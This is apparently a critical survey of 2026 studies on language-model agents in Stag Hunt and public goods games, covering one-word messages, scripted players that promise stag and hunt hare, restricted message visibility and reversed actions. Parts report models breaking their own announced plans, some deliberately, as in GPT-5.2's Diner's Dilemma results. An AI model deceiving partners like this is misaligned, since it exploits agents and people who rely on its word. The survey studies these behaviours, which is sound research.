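The message "stag" worked best, making up 73% of the messages in rounds where agents cooperated. Some agents began with "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which worked less well. Madmoun and Lahlou think this is because these words don't name a choice. "Hunt" is especially unhelpful because both options in the prompt, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare", contained it.

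### Payoffs that don't match the choices

Messages seem to have made almost no difference to how often agents in the groups of pairs chose stag. Madmoun and Lahlou interpret the 50% rate as a sign that messages led agents to attempt the stag only when they would succeed. But they also write that these groups coordinated perfectly once they had messages, and the payoffs they report don't fit a 50% rate.

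With messages, the agents in the groups of pairs earned 30 points each, with no variation. An agent can earn 30 points in three rounds only through three successful stag hunts, so if the groups played three rounds, every agent hunted stag every time. Agents that hunted stag half the time would have averaged at most 19.5 points. Ten rounds in which everyone hunts hare would also pay 30, but then nobody would have hunted stag. Madmoun and Lahlou don't explain the mismatch with the 50% figure. If that figure is wrong, the 48.3% for the mixed groups may be wrong too, which leaves the size of the effect there uncertain.

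The same arithmetic applies to the pairs without messages, which averaged 17.9 points. Hare accounts for about 4.3 of these, since 47.8% of choices were hare and each paid 3. The other 13.6 must have come from successful stag hunts, so about 45% of all choices were part of a successful hunt and only 7% were stag choices that failed. In most rounds, both agents chose stag or both chose hare. If messages did raise their payoff to 30, they did so mainly by turning hare rounds into stag rounds, and much less by preventing failed stag hunts.

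Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that, without messages, the pairs did much better than the mixed groups because models from one family share habits that make coordination easier. But this doesn't fit well with the published prompts, which don't tell an agent who the other players are. The first round also has no history, so a given model receives the same text in both kinds of group. Yet no agent in a mixed group chose stag in any round, while more than half of the choices in the groups of pairs were stag. Shared habits could explain why two agents choose alike, but not why they choose stag only when the group includes another model from their family. Something else probably differed, perhaps the exact models in the pairs or the wording of their prompts.

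### An easy test for a promise

A player who hunts hare in this game gets 3 whatever the others do. A hare hunter therefore gains nothing by persuading anyone to hunt stag, so Aumann's objection to such promises doesn't apply here, and an agent that reads "stag" has little reason to suspect a lie. People in Manchester usually kept their promises under payoffs of this kind. When a hare hunter could gain from a partner's trust, only a quarter of the pairs that had exchanged promises hunted stag together.

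Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that the models trust others to honour their signals, but they tested only the easier case, in which an agent that plans to hunt hare has no reason to say "stag". A harder test could pay a hare hunter 5 if the other three all hunt stag, and 3 otherwise. An agent that planned to hunt hare would then have a reason to say "stag", because it would earn more if the others hunted stag. The chance that all three join would need to be only slightly higher to make hunting stag worthwhile, 37.5% instead of 30%.

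Agents that could send a word also got different instructions. They were told that the word should help them "coordinate with others" and were asked which word was most likely to convince the others to do so. Before choosing an action, they were also asked whether the words they had received showed an intent to cooperate or might be a trick. Agents without messages got none of this, and their prompt drew attention to the risk of coordination failure. Some of the rise from 0% could therefore come from the instructions rather than the words. To measure how much, an experiment could give agents the same instructions as the messaging group and have them choose a word, but never show them anyone else's.

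Madmoun and Lahlou call the experiment a pilot study and don't report how many groups played. They also write that the frontier models GPT-4o and o1-preview cooperated perfectly with messages and not at all without them. But they tested those models in a different game.

### Talk in a public goods game

In that game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and secretly decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to each of the four players. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 32. If nobody contributes, each gets 20, but a player always earns more at this stage by contributing less. After seeing the contributions, players can punish each other, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target. The game lasts ten rounds.

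In this game, unlike the Stag Hunt, a player can gain by defecting while the others cooperate. With the original four models, one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the drop to exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation. Exploitation can't explain a lower average, because it only moves tokens between players, and higher contributions raise the total. Over ten rounds, contributions of 71% should have given each player about 285 tokens before punishment. Punishment would then have reduced each player's payoff by about 158 tokens, compared with 73 in the groups that couldn't talk.

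The reported payoffs give some reason to doubt that both conditions lasted ten rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a version in which they multiplied the pot by 4. With messages, everyone contributed everything and earned 480.0. By the paper's own formula, full contributions pay 80 per round, which makes 800 over ten rounds but exactly 480 over six. Without messages, contributions were 55% and the average payoff was 457.9, which is too high for six rounds at that level of contribution. If the groups with messages also played only six rounds of the standard game, their payoff of 127.5 comes to about 21 per round, against 18 for the groups without messages, so messages raised payoffs per round. The paper doesn't report such a difference in length, so this is only a possibility, but it makes the fall from 184.4 to 127.5 weak evidence that messages lower payoffs.

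The check on OpenAI's models used the version with the multiplier of 4, in which each token a player contributes returns 4/4, or one token, to that player. Contributing therefore doesn't change a player's own payoff, whatever the others do. Before punishment, neither greed nor fear gives a player a reason to hold back. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview all contributed everything once they could exchange a word, but this doesn't show that they would risk hunting a stag alone.

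### Lessons from the wrong game

In their other experiment, Madmoun and Lahlou tried to teach agents to cooperate. Before the ten-round public goods game, the agents played a series of easier games: two-player and four-player Prisoner's Dilemmas, and a public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which appeared at the top of the agents' next prompt.

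| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
| --- | --- |
| None | 211.7 |
| A shorter public goods game | 199.0 |
| The full series in random order | 182.0 |
| The full series in order | 153.6 |
| The full series in order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full series cut payoffs by 27%. One lesson from the four-player Prisoner's Dilemma was that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". In the first round of the final game, a DeepSeek agent cited the Prisoner's Dilemma stage and defected to avoid being the only cooperator. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism, and found it in 62% of the agents' reasoning after the full series.

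The last row of the table shows a test of whether the lessons caused the pessimism and low payoffs. Agents played the same games but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully. Pessimism dropped below 5% and payoffs rose by almost 100 tokens. These agents also did better than agents with no preparation, which is harder to interpret because the prompts carried only the lessons from one game to the next, and the bland ones contained nothing to learn. Chance may explain some of the difference, since untrained agents in the message experiment played nominally the same game as those in the first row but earned 184.4 tokens instead of 211.7.

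The DeepSeek agent defected out of fear, the motive that matters in a Stag Hunt. A lesson that others will defect may be accurate in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where it changes little because defecting is the better choice anyway. In a Stag Hunt, the same lesson may push an agent's trust below the threshold, so that it gives up a joint task its partner was ready to attempt. Madmoun and Lahlou didn't test whether the lessons carry over to a Stag Hunt, and they didn't try a series that starts with a coordination game, which they say might have worked better.

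### What helps when defection pays

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left cheap talk out of *CoopEval*, their comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, because defecting remains the better choice whatever the players say to each other. They tested four mechanisms that change the game itself. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers do best by narrowly undercutting each other. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, in every combination.

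Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The mechanisms work like this:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with an 80% chance after each round and remember the last three rounds. By the calculation in the first section, Trigger players expect 10 points together, and a defector who meets one expects 7. Two defectors expect 5 each, and a Trigger player who meets a defector expects 4. An agent then needs only 25% confidence that its partner is also playing Trigger.
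- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** An agent can hand its choice to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both have delegated, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then pays 2 instead of 1 if the partner delegates, and never pays less than defecting.
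- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments between themselves that depend on what they do. If a lone defector must pay its partner 1.5, the defector's 3 and the cooperator's 0 both become 1.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does.

The contract removes both greed and fear because the money goes to the player who would otherwise have lost out. The fine in the first section removed only greed because nobody received the money.

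Agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. The table gives the average payoff over the four games, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates fully. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better earners spread |
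| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts did best, but results varied so much from game to game that it is uncertain whether mediation or repetition did better. The last column is encouraging because, under three of the mechanisms, the models that cooperated with each other earned the most in the end. The agents mostly justified their choices by their own payoff.

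The poor results for reputation matter more for the Stag Hunt, because a good record is an obvious way to reassure a partner. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Seeing more of the partner's history also made them cooperate less.

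Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation as an equilibrium. The mechanisms that depend on future rounds do so only if those rounds are likely enough. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and turn down any contract, so agents with one of these mechanisms can still face the Stag Hunt's problem of choosing between a good equilibrium and a bad one.

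Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt as a baseline. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag, even though neither could gain by deserting a partner. Every mechanism solved this except contracts, which failed for GPT-4o and the small Qwen model. They suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models. If so, contracts, which worked best against greed, were a poor choice where agents only needed reassurance. They didn't test messages in this game, so the results don't show whether a single word would have solved the problem more simply.

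### Does likeness give assurance?

An agent might also trust its partner more if told that the two make decisions in similar ways. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Nine models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as CoopEval's. Five of them also played a Stag Hunt, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

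In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Most of the reasoning behind this was selfish. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if s is above one half. Several models wrote out this calculation.

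This calculation is controversial because it treats the agent's own choice as evidence about a choice it can't influence, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that way and defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent, cooperating 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

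An agent in a Stag Hunt doesn't have to take sides in that dispute. If it is inclined towards stag, it can infer that a similar partner probably is too. If that raises its confidence above the trust threshold, stag is the best response under either theory. But an agent inclined towards hare can infer in the same way that its partner probably leans towards hare, which gives it more reason to be cautious. An agent that knows its partner will match it can predict the partner's choice only if it already knows its own.

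On the evidential view, similarity between the agents does favour stag. Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for similar agents, in which a player who considers switching assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability b. If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the only equilibrium is the best outcome the players can reach by acting alike. If the two software agents from the first section, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, are both fixing bugs, each expects 4b from switching to the rewrite and 2 from staying. Switching is therefore better once b exceeds one half.

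The general condition is b > (P − S) / (R − S). Unlike the trust threshold, it depends on how much better the joint outcome is than the safe one. With R at 104 and T at 103, as in the first section, the trust threshold is still two thirds, but agents that reason this way need a similarity of only about 2%.

The experiment couldn't show much of this effect, because the models already chose stag at high rates when nobody mentioned similarity. They responded mainly to low scores, by hunting stag less. Claude hunted stag less often at any score below 80% than with no score, but its stag rate never fell below half. GPT-5.4 mini's stag rate didn't rise or fall steadily with the score, and Kundu and colleagues say they can't explain this with game theory.

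Those starting rates are far higher than the 0% in Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups. The models here were newer, and each had one partner instead of three. The need for reassurance evidently varies a lot with the model and the setting, since GPT-5.2 often failed to settle on stag in CoopEval.

A similarity score justifies trust only if it reflects something relevant. Kundu and colleagues told models that the scores came from particular tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and difficult exam questions. The source made little difference to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude responded even to scores supposedly based on random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these as noise, except when the score was 100%. Three models also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Instructions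 about coordinating, and not just the words exchanged, may therefore have influenced the agents in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment.

Models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. On the exam questions, their answers differed so much that similarity scores based on actual agreement led to almost universal defection, with an average payoff of 1.02. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, the average payoff rose to 1.62.

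The best scores based on actual agreement, from the personality and moral questions, recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above mediation in CoopEval but caution that the comparison is rough. They also seem to compare results from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with an average over four games, and Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

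A meaningless score can still be useful in a Stag Hunt if both agents respond to it. If each takes a random score of 90% as a reason to hunt stag, both catch the stag, and neither would have done better by ignoring the score. Even an agent that knew the score was meaningless would do better to hunt stag, provided it knew that its partner believed the score. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that agent could exploit its partner instead.

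## Language models when messages are false, altered or restricted

In the experiments with one-word messages, every player was a language model that chose its own word and action, and every player saw all the words. Agents outside a laboratory can't count on either condition. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested what happens when one player's word is false, and when agents see only some of the words. It kept the four-player game, with 10 points each for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for a failed stag hunt.

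### A player that says "stag" and hunts hare

El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four language models with a short script that broadcast "stag" and hunted hare in every round, so that one player's promises would always be false. They call such a player Byzantine, after a computer science problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. The other three players came from the model families in Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups. El Mir and colleagues prompted them to maximise their own score and did not mention that a player might be a script. Each group played five rounds, with a full record of earlier words, choices and payoffs. The table gives results for 20 groups per column.

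| | No script | One script | Two scripts | One script that hunts hare half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models' stag choices, round 1 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Round 2 | 91% | 43% | 23% | 62% |
| Round 5 | 85% | 38% | 33% | 48% |
| All rounds | 89% | 50% | 43% | 61% |
| Rounds in which all four hunted stag | 77% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Average payoff of the language models | 8.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

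Joint success fell from 77% to 0%, but the stag needs all four players and one of them never hunts it, so the result would be 0% however the others behaved. The drop therefore can't show how the language models responded, and their individual choices are more informative.

(With no script, the models chose stag 89% of the time, a little below the 96.7% that Madmoun and Lahlou give in their conclusion for the original one-word experiment. That figure is twice the 48.3% in their results, so the lower number may have counted messages as well as choices in its total. This would also explain why it didn't fit the payoffs.)

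In round 1, the script's "stag" message looked the same as any other player's, and nearly every model trusted it. By round 2, all the models had seen one player promise stag and hunt hare, and more than half of their choices were hare.

Suppose an agent starts by assuming that a player is equally likely to keep its promises at any rate from 0 to 100%. If the player breaks its first promise, the agent should put the chance that it keeps the next one at 1/3. If the player keeps breaking its promises, that chance falls to 1/4 after two and 1/6 after four. Stag is worth choosing only if the whole group has at least a 30% chance of turning up. So if the agent were sure of the other two players, stag would just be worth choosing in round 2, after one broken promise, but not in later rounds.

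By round 5 the scripted player had broken all four of its promises, yet the models still chose stag 38% of the time, which was misplaced trust given that record. They had some reason to keep trying, since a group that recovered would earn each player 7 points more per round than hunting hare, and the prompt didn't reveal how many rounds were left. But the other players had usually given up as well, so recovery required several players to return to stag at once.

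The three language models had no reason to hunt stag with the script that never did, but with the script that hunted hare half the time, they still faced a Stag Hunt among themselves. If all three had always hunted stag, they would have succeeded in half the rounds and averaged 5 points, more than hare pays. For stag to be worthwhile for one model, each of the other two had to be about 77% likely to hunt it. The models hunted stag 61% of the time, but all four players did so in only 12% of rounds, so a stag choice earned about 2 points on average.

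As a group, the models didn't distinguish the two cases very well. In the last round, they chose stag 48% of the time with the unreliable script and 38% with the hopeless one, a difference that could be chance with only 20 groups per script.

El Mir and colleagues say the unreliable script captured the surplus from cooperation, because it averaged 2.64 points against 2.37 for the language models. The uncertainty on each figure is more than 0.7, so the difference may not be real. The script also averaged less than the 3 points it would have earned by always hunting hare, and far less than the 8 that players averaged in groups without a script. A hare hunter in this game gains nothing from being believed, so the script models sabotage or malfunction rather than the partner in Aumann's objection, which lies for gain.

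### Models that stop and models that persist

The average of 50% stag choices combines two kinds of behaviour. El Mir and colleagues say that a model permanently stopped choosing stag if it chose hare in every round after the first broken promise it saw. They call a model defection-prone if it did this in more than half of its trials, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. The table shows how often each model stopped, out of the trials in which the script hadn't replaced it. Each of the three four-player line-ups had a different set of models.

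| | Four players, first line-up | Second line-up | Third line-up | Five players | Six players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral | 13 of 13 | 15 of 15 | 17 of 17 | 11 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| DeepSeek | 19 of 19 | – | 15 of 15 | 14 of 14 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 17 of 17 | – | – | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | – | 13 of 13 | 14 of 14 | 5 of 11 | 5 of 16 |
| Qwen | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 18 |
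| Llama | 3 of 13 | – | – | 0 of 14 | 1 of 18 |

Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always stopped, and Llama nearly always carried on. The other models are harder to label. GPT-4o stopped every time in groups of four but less than half the time in groups of five and six. El Mir and colleagues therefore classify it as defection-prone in one table and cooperation-persistent in another, and mark it as consistent in both. Claude went from always stopping to stopping in 8 trials out of 14. Qwen would have been defection-prone in the second line-up if it had stopped in one more trial.

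The larger groups also contained different models, so these figures can't show whether GPT-4o responded to the number of players or to the other models in the group. Some of its results weren't responses to betrayal, because in the four-player groups it often hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. El Mir and colleagues counted those trials as stopping. In one of them, GPT-4o read four promises to hunt stag and treated differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty.

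The models' written reasoning helps to explain the split. In round 2, Mixtral noted that one player had said "stag" but hunted hare, predicted that the player would do so again, and took the safe 3 points. In round 5 of another trial, Qwen also noted that one player had hunted hare every time, but it gave more weight to the repeated use of cooperative words, which it decided might indicate growing trust, and hunted stag.

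Defection-prone models averaged 2.42 points per round and persistent ones 0.45. El Mir and colleagues call this gap an alignment tax, meaning that training a model to be cooperative may leave it open to exploitation. They say they can't tell whether training caused the difference. Another problem is that persisting wasn't generous, because when one player is certain to hunt hare, a stag hunter gives up 3 points and nobody else gains. A model maximizing the group's total would also have hunted hare. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector at least makes the defector better off.

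### Promises that models break without a script

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied how often newer models break their own promises without being told to, a less extreme case than a script that always lies. Groups of five copies of one model played ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted.

One of the six games was Weakest Link, a version of the effort game that van Huyck and colleagues used with people, in which the lowest effort determines everyone's reward. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in this game, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none out of 1,000. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits the bill equally and each member gains by ordering the expensive meal. This fits the argument about incentives, because a diner who orders the expensive meal gains if the others order the cheap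 one, while a Weakest Link player who puts in little effort gains nothing if the others try harder.

An agent can break its announcement without having lied. The agents spoke in turn, so after one announced high effort, a later speaker might announce low effort, and the first would then do best to reduce its own. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Shi and colleagues therefore compare each announcement with the agent's private plan as well as its action, and count a deviation as premeditated if the plan already described it. They point out that the plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

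GPT-5.2's rate in Weakest Link fell from 57% in the first round to 11% in the last. An agent new to these players would have had good reason to doubt what they said at first and to believe it a few rounds later.

### Words that agents can't see

El Mir and colleagues' second experiment used four language models and no scripted players, but not every player saw every word. In the ring arrangement, each player saw its two neighbours' words but not the opposite player's. In the star, the middle player saw everyone's words, and the other three saw only the middle player's.

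They ran each arrangement with two prompts. The disclosed version told agents whose messages they could see and that the rest were hidden. The silent version hid the same messages and gave no sign that anything was missing.

| Rounds in which all four hunted stag | Every word visible | Ring | Star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Silent | 100% | 100% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents stopped cooperating mainly because they knew information was missing and began to worry about the players they couldn't see, and only slightly because of the missing words themselves.

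The ring shows why such a worry could be reasonable. If the players are numbered 1 to 4 in order, players 1 and 3 sit opposite each other and both see the messages of 2 and 4. If 2 and 4 say "stag" and both 1 and 3 believe them, each of 1 and 3 must still guess whether the other will hunt stag. They are then playing a two-player Stag Hunt without messages, and each needs to be about 30% confident that the other will do so. An outer player in the star has two such partners and needs to be about 55% confident in each. The models' stag rates fit this pattern, since they were lower in the disclosed star (24%) than in the disclosed ring (35%).

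The two prompts differed in other ways, though, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to disclosure:

- The disclosed prompt asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and added the question "Is it safe to cooperate?"
- The silent prompt left out the number of players, which the disclosed prompt gave as four.
- The silent prompt also removed the unseen players' past choices from the record.

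The first column shows that wording alone had an effect. Nothing was hidden from anyone there, yet success was 70% with one prompt and 100% with the other. In the first experiment, the groups without a script also saw every word, and they succeeded 77% of the time. Their prompt differed from the silent one only in stating the number of players.

Because the prompt leaves out the number of players, an agent in the silent ring, which reads two other players' words, may well assume that it is in a group of three. It would then need 55% confidence in each partner, whereas an agent that knew it had three partners would need 67%. Some omission of this kind was hard to avoid, since an agent that knew there were four players would notice a missing word. A cleaner test could give every agent the silent prompt and add a sentence for half the groups saying that some words may be hidden.

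Even so, disclosure probably matters. With the disclosed prompt, success fell from 70% to 5% when the messages of one player in three were hidden, while with the silent prompt the same change made no difference. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports a milder effect of the same kind in a simpler task. Groups of agents had to agree on one of the numbers they had started with, and had no preference among them. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that saboteurs might be present, and in 75.4% without the warning, although neither condition included saboteurs. The prompt without the warning also assured agents that everyone was honest, so the difference could come from the reassurance as much as from the warning.

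El Mir and colleagues suggest that telling agents how their network is laid out can be a security weakness. I'm wary of concluding that designers should withhold the layout. The agents in the silent ring hunted stag without knowing that their evidence was incomplete, and this worked because the unseen player hunted stag too. If that player had been the script from the first experiment, an agent opposite it would have seen two kept promises and a failed hunt, with nothing in the record to explain why the hunt failed.

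El Mir and colleagues combined a script with the star. The language models chose stag 13% of the time when the script was in the middle, so that its "stag" was the only word the other players saw, and 28% of the time when it was one of the outer players. The researchers say that the false messages and the restricted view multiply each other's effect. The 13% fits that description, because the star alone gave 24% and the script alone cut stag choices from 89% to 50%, which together would predict about 13%. The 28% doesn't fit, since it is no lower than the 24% in a star without a script.

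### Actions reversed after the agent has chosen

An agent can also fail its partners unintentionally, because something goes wrong between its choice and the action. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) built this kind of failure into the Stag Hunt in *Be Careful Who You Trust*. The agents choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones did and why. The simulator picks some agents at random and reverses every choice they make. If such an agent chooses stag, the simulator records hare, and the same model writes a new one-sentence reason for hare. The other agents see only the altered version and don't know that the simulator is reversing anyone's choices.

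Seven models took part, each playing in groups of its own copies. The main results come from groups of five in which a stag hunt succeeded if at least three agents joined it. Stag hunters got 4 each if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hare hunters always got 2. To expect as much from stag as from hare, an agent therefore had to believe there was a 50% chance that at least two of the other four would hunt stag, or about a 39% chance for each.

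Taking turns should make this game easier than choosing at the same time. If the last agent sees two others hunting stag, it does best to join them. The fourth agent can work that out, so it should hunt stag if even one agent before it has done so, and the same reasoning extends back to the first agent. If nobody's choice is reversed, the agents have little reason to fear hunting alone.

Liu and colleagues calculated success twice, once from what the agents originally chose and once from the actions that counted.

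| Agents reversed, out of five | Stag hunters left if all five choose stag | Success by original choices | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 1 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the agents had not lost trust in each other, although the last column alone might suggest that they had. In 78% of rounds, at least three of the five still chose stag, but the simulator prevented the hunt. With three or more agents reversed, a group in which everyone chooses stag is bound to fail.

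The few successes with four reversals are just as misleading, because they depended on some agents choosing not to cooperate. Only one agent acts as it chose, so the group can reach three stag hunters only if at least two of the reversed agents chose hare.

The higher figure also doesn't show how groups would have done without reversals, because later agents saw the altered actions before choosing and may have become less willing to cooperate. Groups of five never played without a reversed agent, so there is no proper baseline. This matters fairly little for the average, since success by original choices was already 97% with one agent reversed, leaving little room for improvement, but it matters more for comparing models. In the uncorrupted games that Liu and colleagues ran, mostly with two players, five of the seven models earned the full 4 points, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.56. If it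 also did badly in the altered games, it might be worse at the Stag Hunt in general rather than more confused by altered actions.

The agents' willingness to choose stag is also harder to interpret because the prompt gave each agent the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, so choosing stag was partly following instructions. El Mir and colleagues instead instructed each agent to maximise its own score.

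### Willing agents and failed hunts

An engineer who wants to know whether the software agents will finish their rewrite needs the actual outcomes. If the rewrite keeps failing, the engineer needs the agents' original choices to tell whether to make them more confident in each other or to repair whatever is interfering with their work. More reassurance would not have helped the groups with four reversals in Liu and colleagues' study.

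Neither score measures whether choosing stag was wise. The agents whose choices still counted were willing to cooperate, but they would have scored more by choosing hare, which would have given them 2 points. With four agents' choices reversed, the remaining agent averaged 1.44 points. With three reversed, the average was 1.70. If the original choices had taken effect, the averages would have been 3.03 and 3.22.

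The agents did respond to the actions they saw. Liu and colleagues compared their choices with a simple rule. It estimates how likely each of the others is to hunt stag from the share of stag among the actions seen so far, and chooses stag if the estimate is above the threshold. The rule matched 83% of choices overall but only about 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's. An agent that chose stag out of habit would also match the rule whenever most of the visible actions were stag, so the 83% isn't strong evidence that the models weigh up their chances in this way. The evidence is better for groups in which three or four agents' choices were shown reversed, because the visible actions predicted the models' choices more accurately than the original choices did.

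Relying on the visible actions was sensible in this experiment because those actions took effect. An agent that read "hare" was correctly informed of the other player's action, and only the reason beside it was invented. So despite its title, the paper studies unreliable actions more than false messages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal changes both what agents see and what happens. They suggest separating the two by altering only the record and letting the original choices take effect.

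Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied how much an agent should care whether a partner meant to hunt hare or otherwise defect. They used learning programs that weren't language models, mainly in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each action has a small chance of flipping. One program treated a defection as deliberate, and the other estimated how likely it was to be an accident. For example, if an agent is 90% sure its partner means to cooperate and knows that 10% of actions flip, it should judge a single defection equally likely to be deliberate or accidental.

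Estimating intentions helped against a partner that copied the agent's last move. It was less reliable when two programs that both estimated intentions played each other. They cooperated well when 5% of actions were flipped, but at 15% they cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds. Each program's retaliation gave the other more evidence that it was hostile.

Mahadew and Shock also report that estimating intentions helps less in the Stag Hunt, where knowing the intention makes less difference to the decision. In the example of the two software agents, each should work on the rewrite only if the other is more than 2/3 likely to complete its half. If one agent always tries to do its half, its partner should fix bugs when those attempts fail 40% of the time, but join the rewrite when they fail 10% of the time. The partner needs to predict the action, and knowing the intention helps because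 an agent that played hare on purpose is more likely to play it again than one that did so by mistake.

Language models occasionally make such slips even when no simulator causes them. El Mir and colleagues found 29 cases in 12,600 where a model's reasoning clearly supported one action but its answer gave the other. In one, DeepSeek wrote that hunting stag was the safest choice and then chose hare. When all four players have to join, a slip rate of 0.2% would spoil fewer than one hunt in a hundred, so these slips can't explain much of what they observed.

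### Ten agents and whom they can watch

Agents can base their choices on each other's actions as well as on messages. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) treated the choice of which agents see what as a tool for whoever runs the group. Their ten agents couldn't talk, but after each round they all learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many had chosen hare. The experimenters could add links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions.

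In the Stag Hunt, all ten agents had to hunt stag for the hunt to succeed. Each agent received 20 if it succeeded, while those who hunted stag received 0 if it failed. An agent that hunted hare received 12. Hunting stag was therefore worthwhile only if an agent saw at least a 60% chance that all nine others would join, which means about 94% confidence in each. The group played 20 rounds.

Ilami and Heydari chose the links in two ways. To vary the amount of information, they added between 0 and 90 links at random, 90 being enough for everyone to see everyone. To vary the pattern, they kept the number at 40 and compared four layouts:

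- **Hub.** A few agents have many more links than the rest.
- **Regular.** Every agent has the same number.
- **Barbell.** Two tight groups have only a narrow bridge between them.
- **Expander.** The links mix the whole group together, with no separate clusters.

The links stayed the same from the second round on. Ilami and Heydari ran each condition 12 times and scored it by the group's total payoff, weighting later rounds slightly less. On that scale, ten agents that always hunted hare would score about 1,540, and ten that always hunted stag would score about 2,566. The last column of the table shows where each result falls between those two scores.

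| Links | Score | Share of the possible gain over hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,082 | 53% |
| 25, at random | 1,857 | 31% |
| 70, at random | 2,411 | 85% |
| All 90 | 2,408 | 85% |
| 40, hub | 2,432 | 87% |
| 40, regular | 2,431 | 87% |
| 40, expander | 2,428 | 87% |
| 40, barbell | 2,536 | 97% |

Ilami and Heydari found no significant effect of either the number of links or their layout. Their explanation is that the agents coordinated almost perfectly even without links, which left no room for improvement. The scores don't support that explanation very well, because groups without links got only about half of the possible gain.

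Large differences between runs may be a better explanation. The average score was 326 points higher with all the links than with none, yet if you picked one run at random from each condition, the run without links would be slightly more likely to have the higher score. That can happen if most groups do well in both conditions and a few do very badly without links. Failed stag hunts lower scores sharply. When nine agents hunt stag and one hunts hare, the group gets a total of 12 points for the round, compared with 120 if everyone had hunted hare. With only 12 runs per condition, a few groups that fail this way can change the average a lot, so links might prevent some of these failures even if the experiment is too small to show it.

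The links also added little information that an agent needed. A single absence ruins the hunt, so an agent needs to know whether anyone chose hare, and every agent learned that after each round anyway. In El Mir and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the ring kept agents from seeing words they had no other way of learning.

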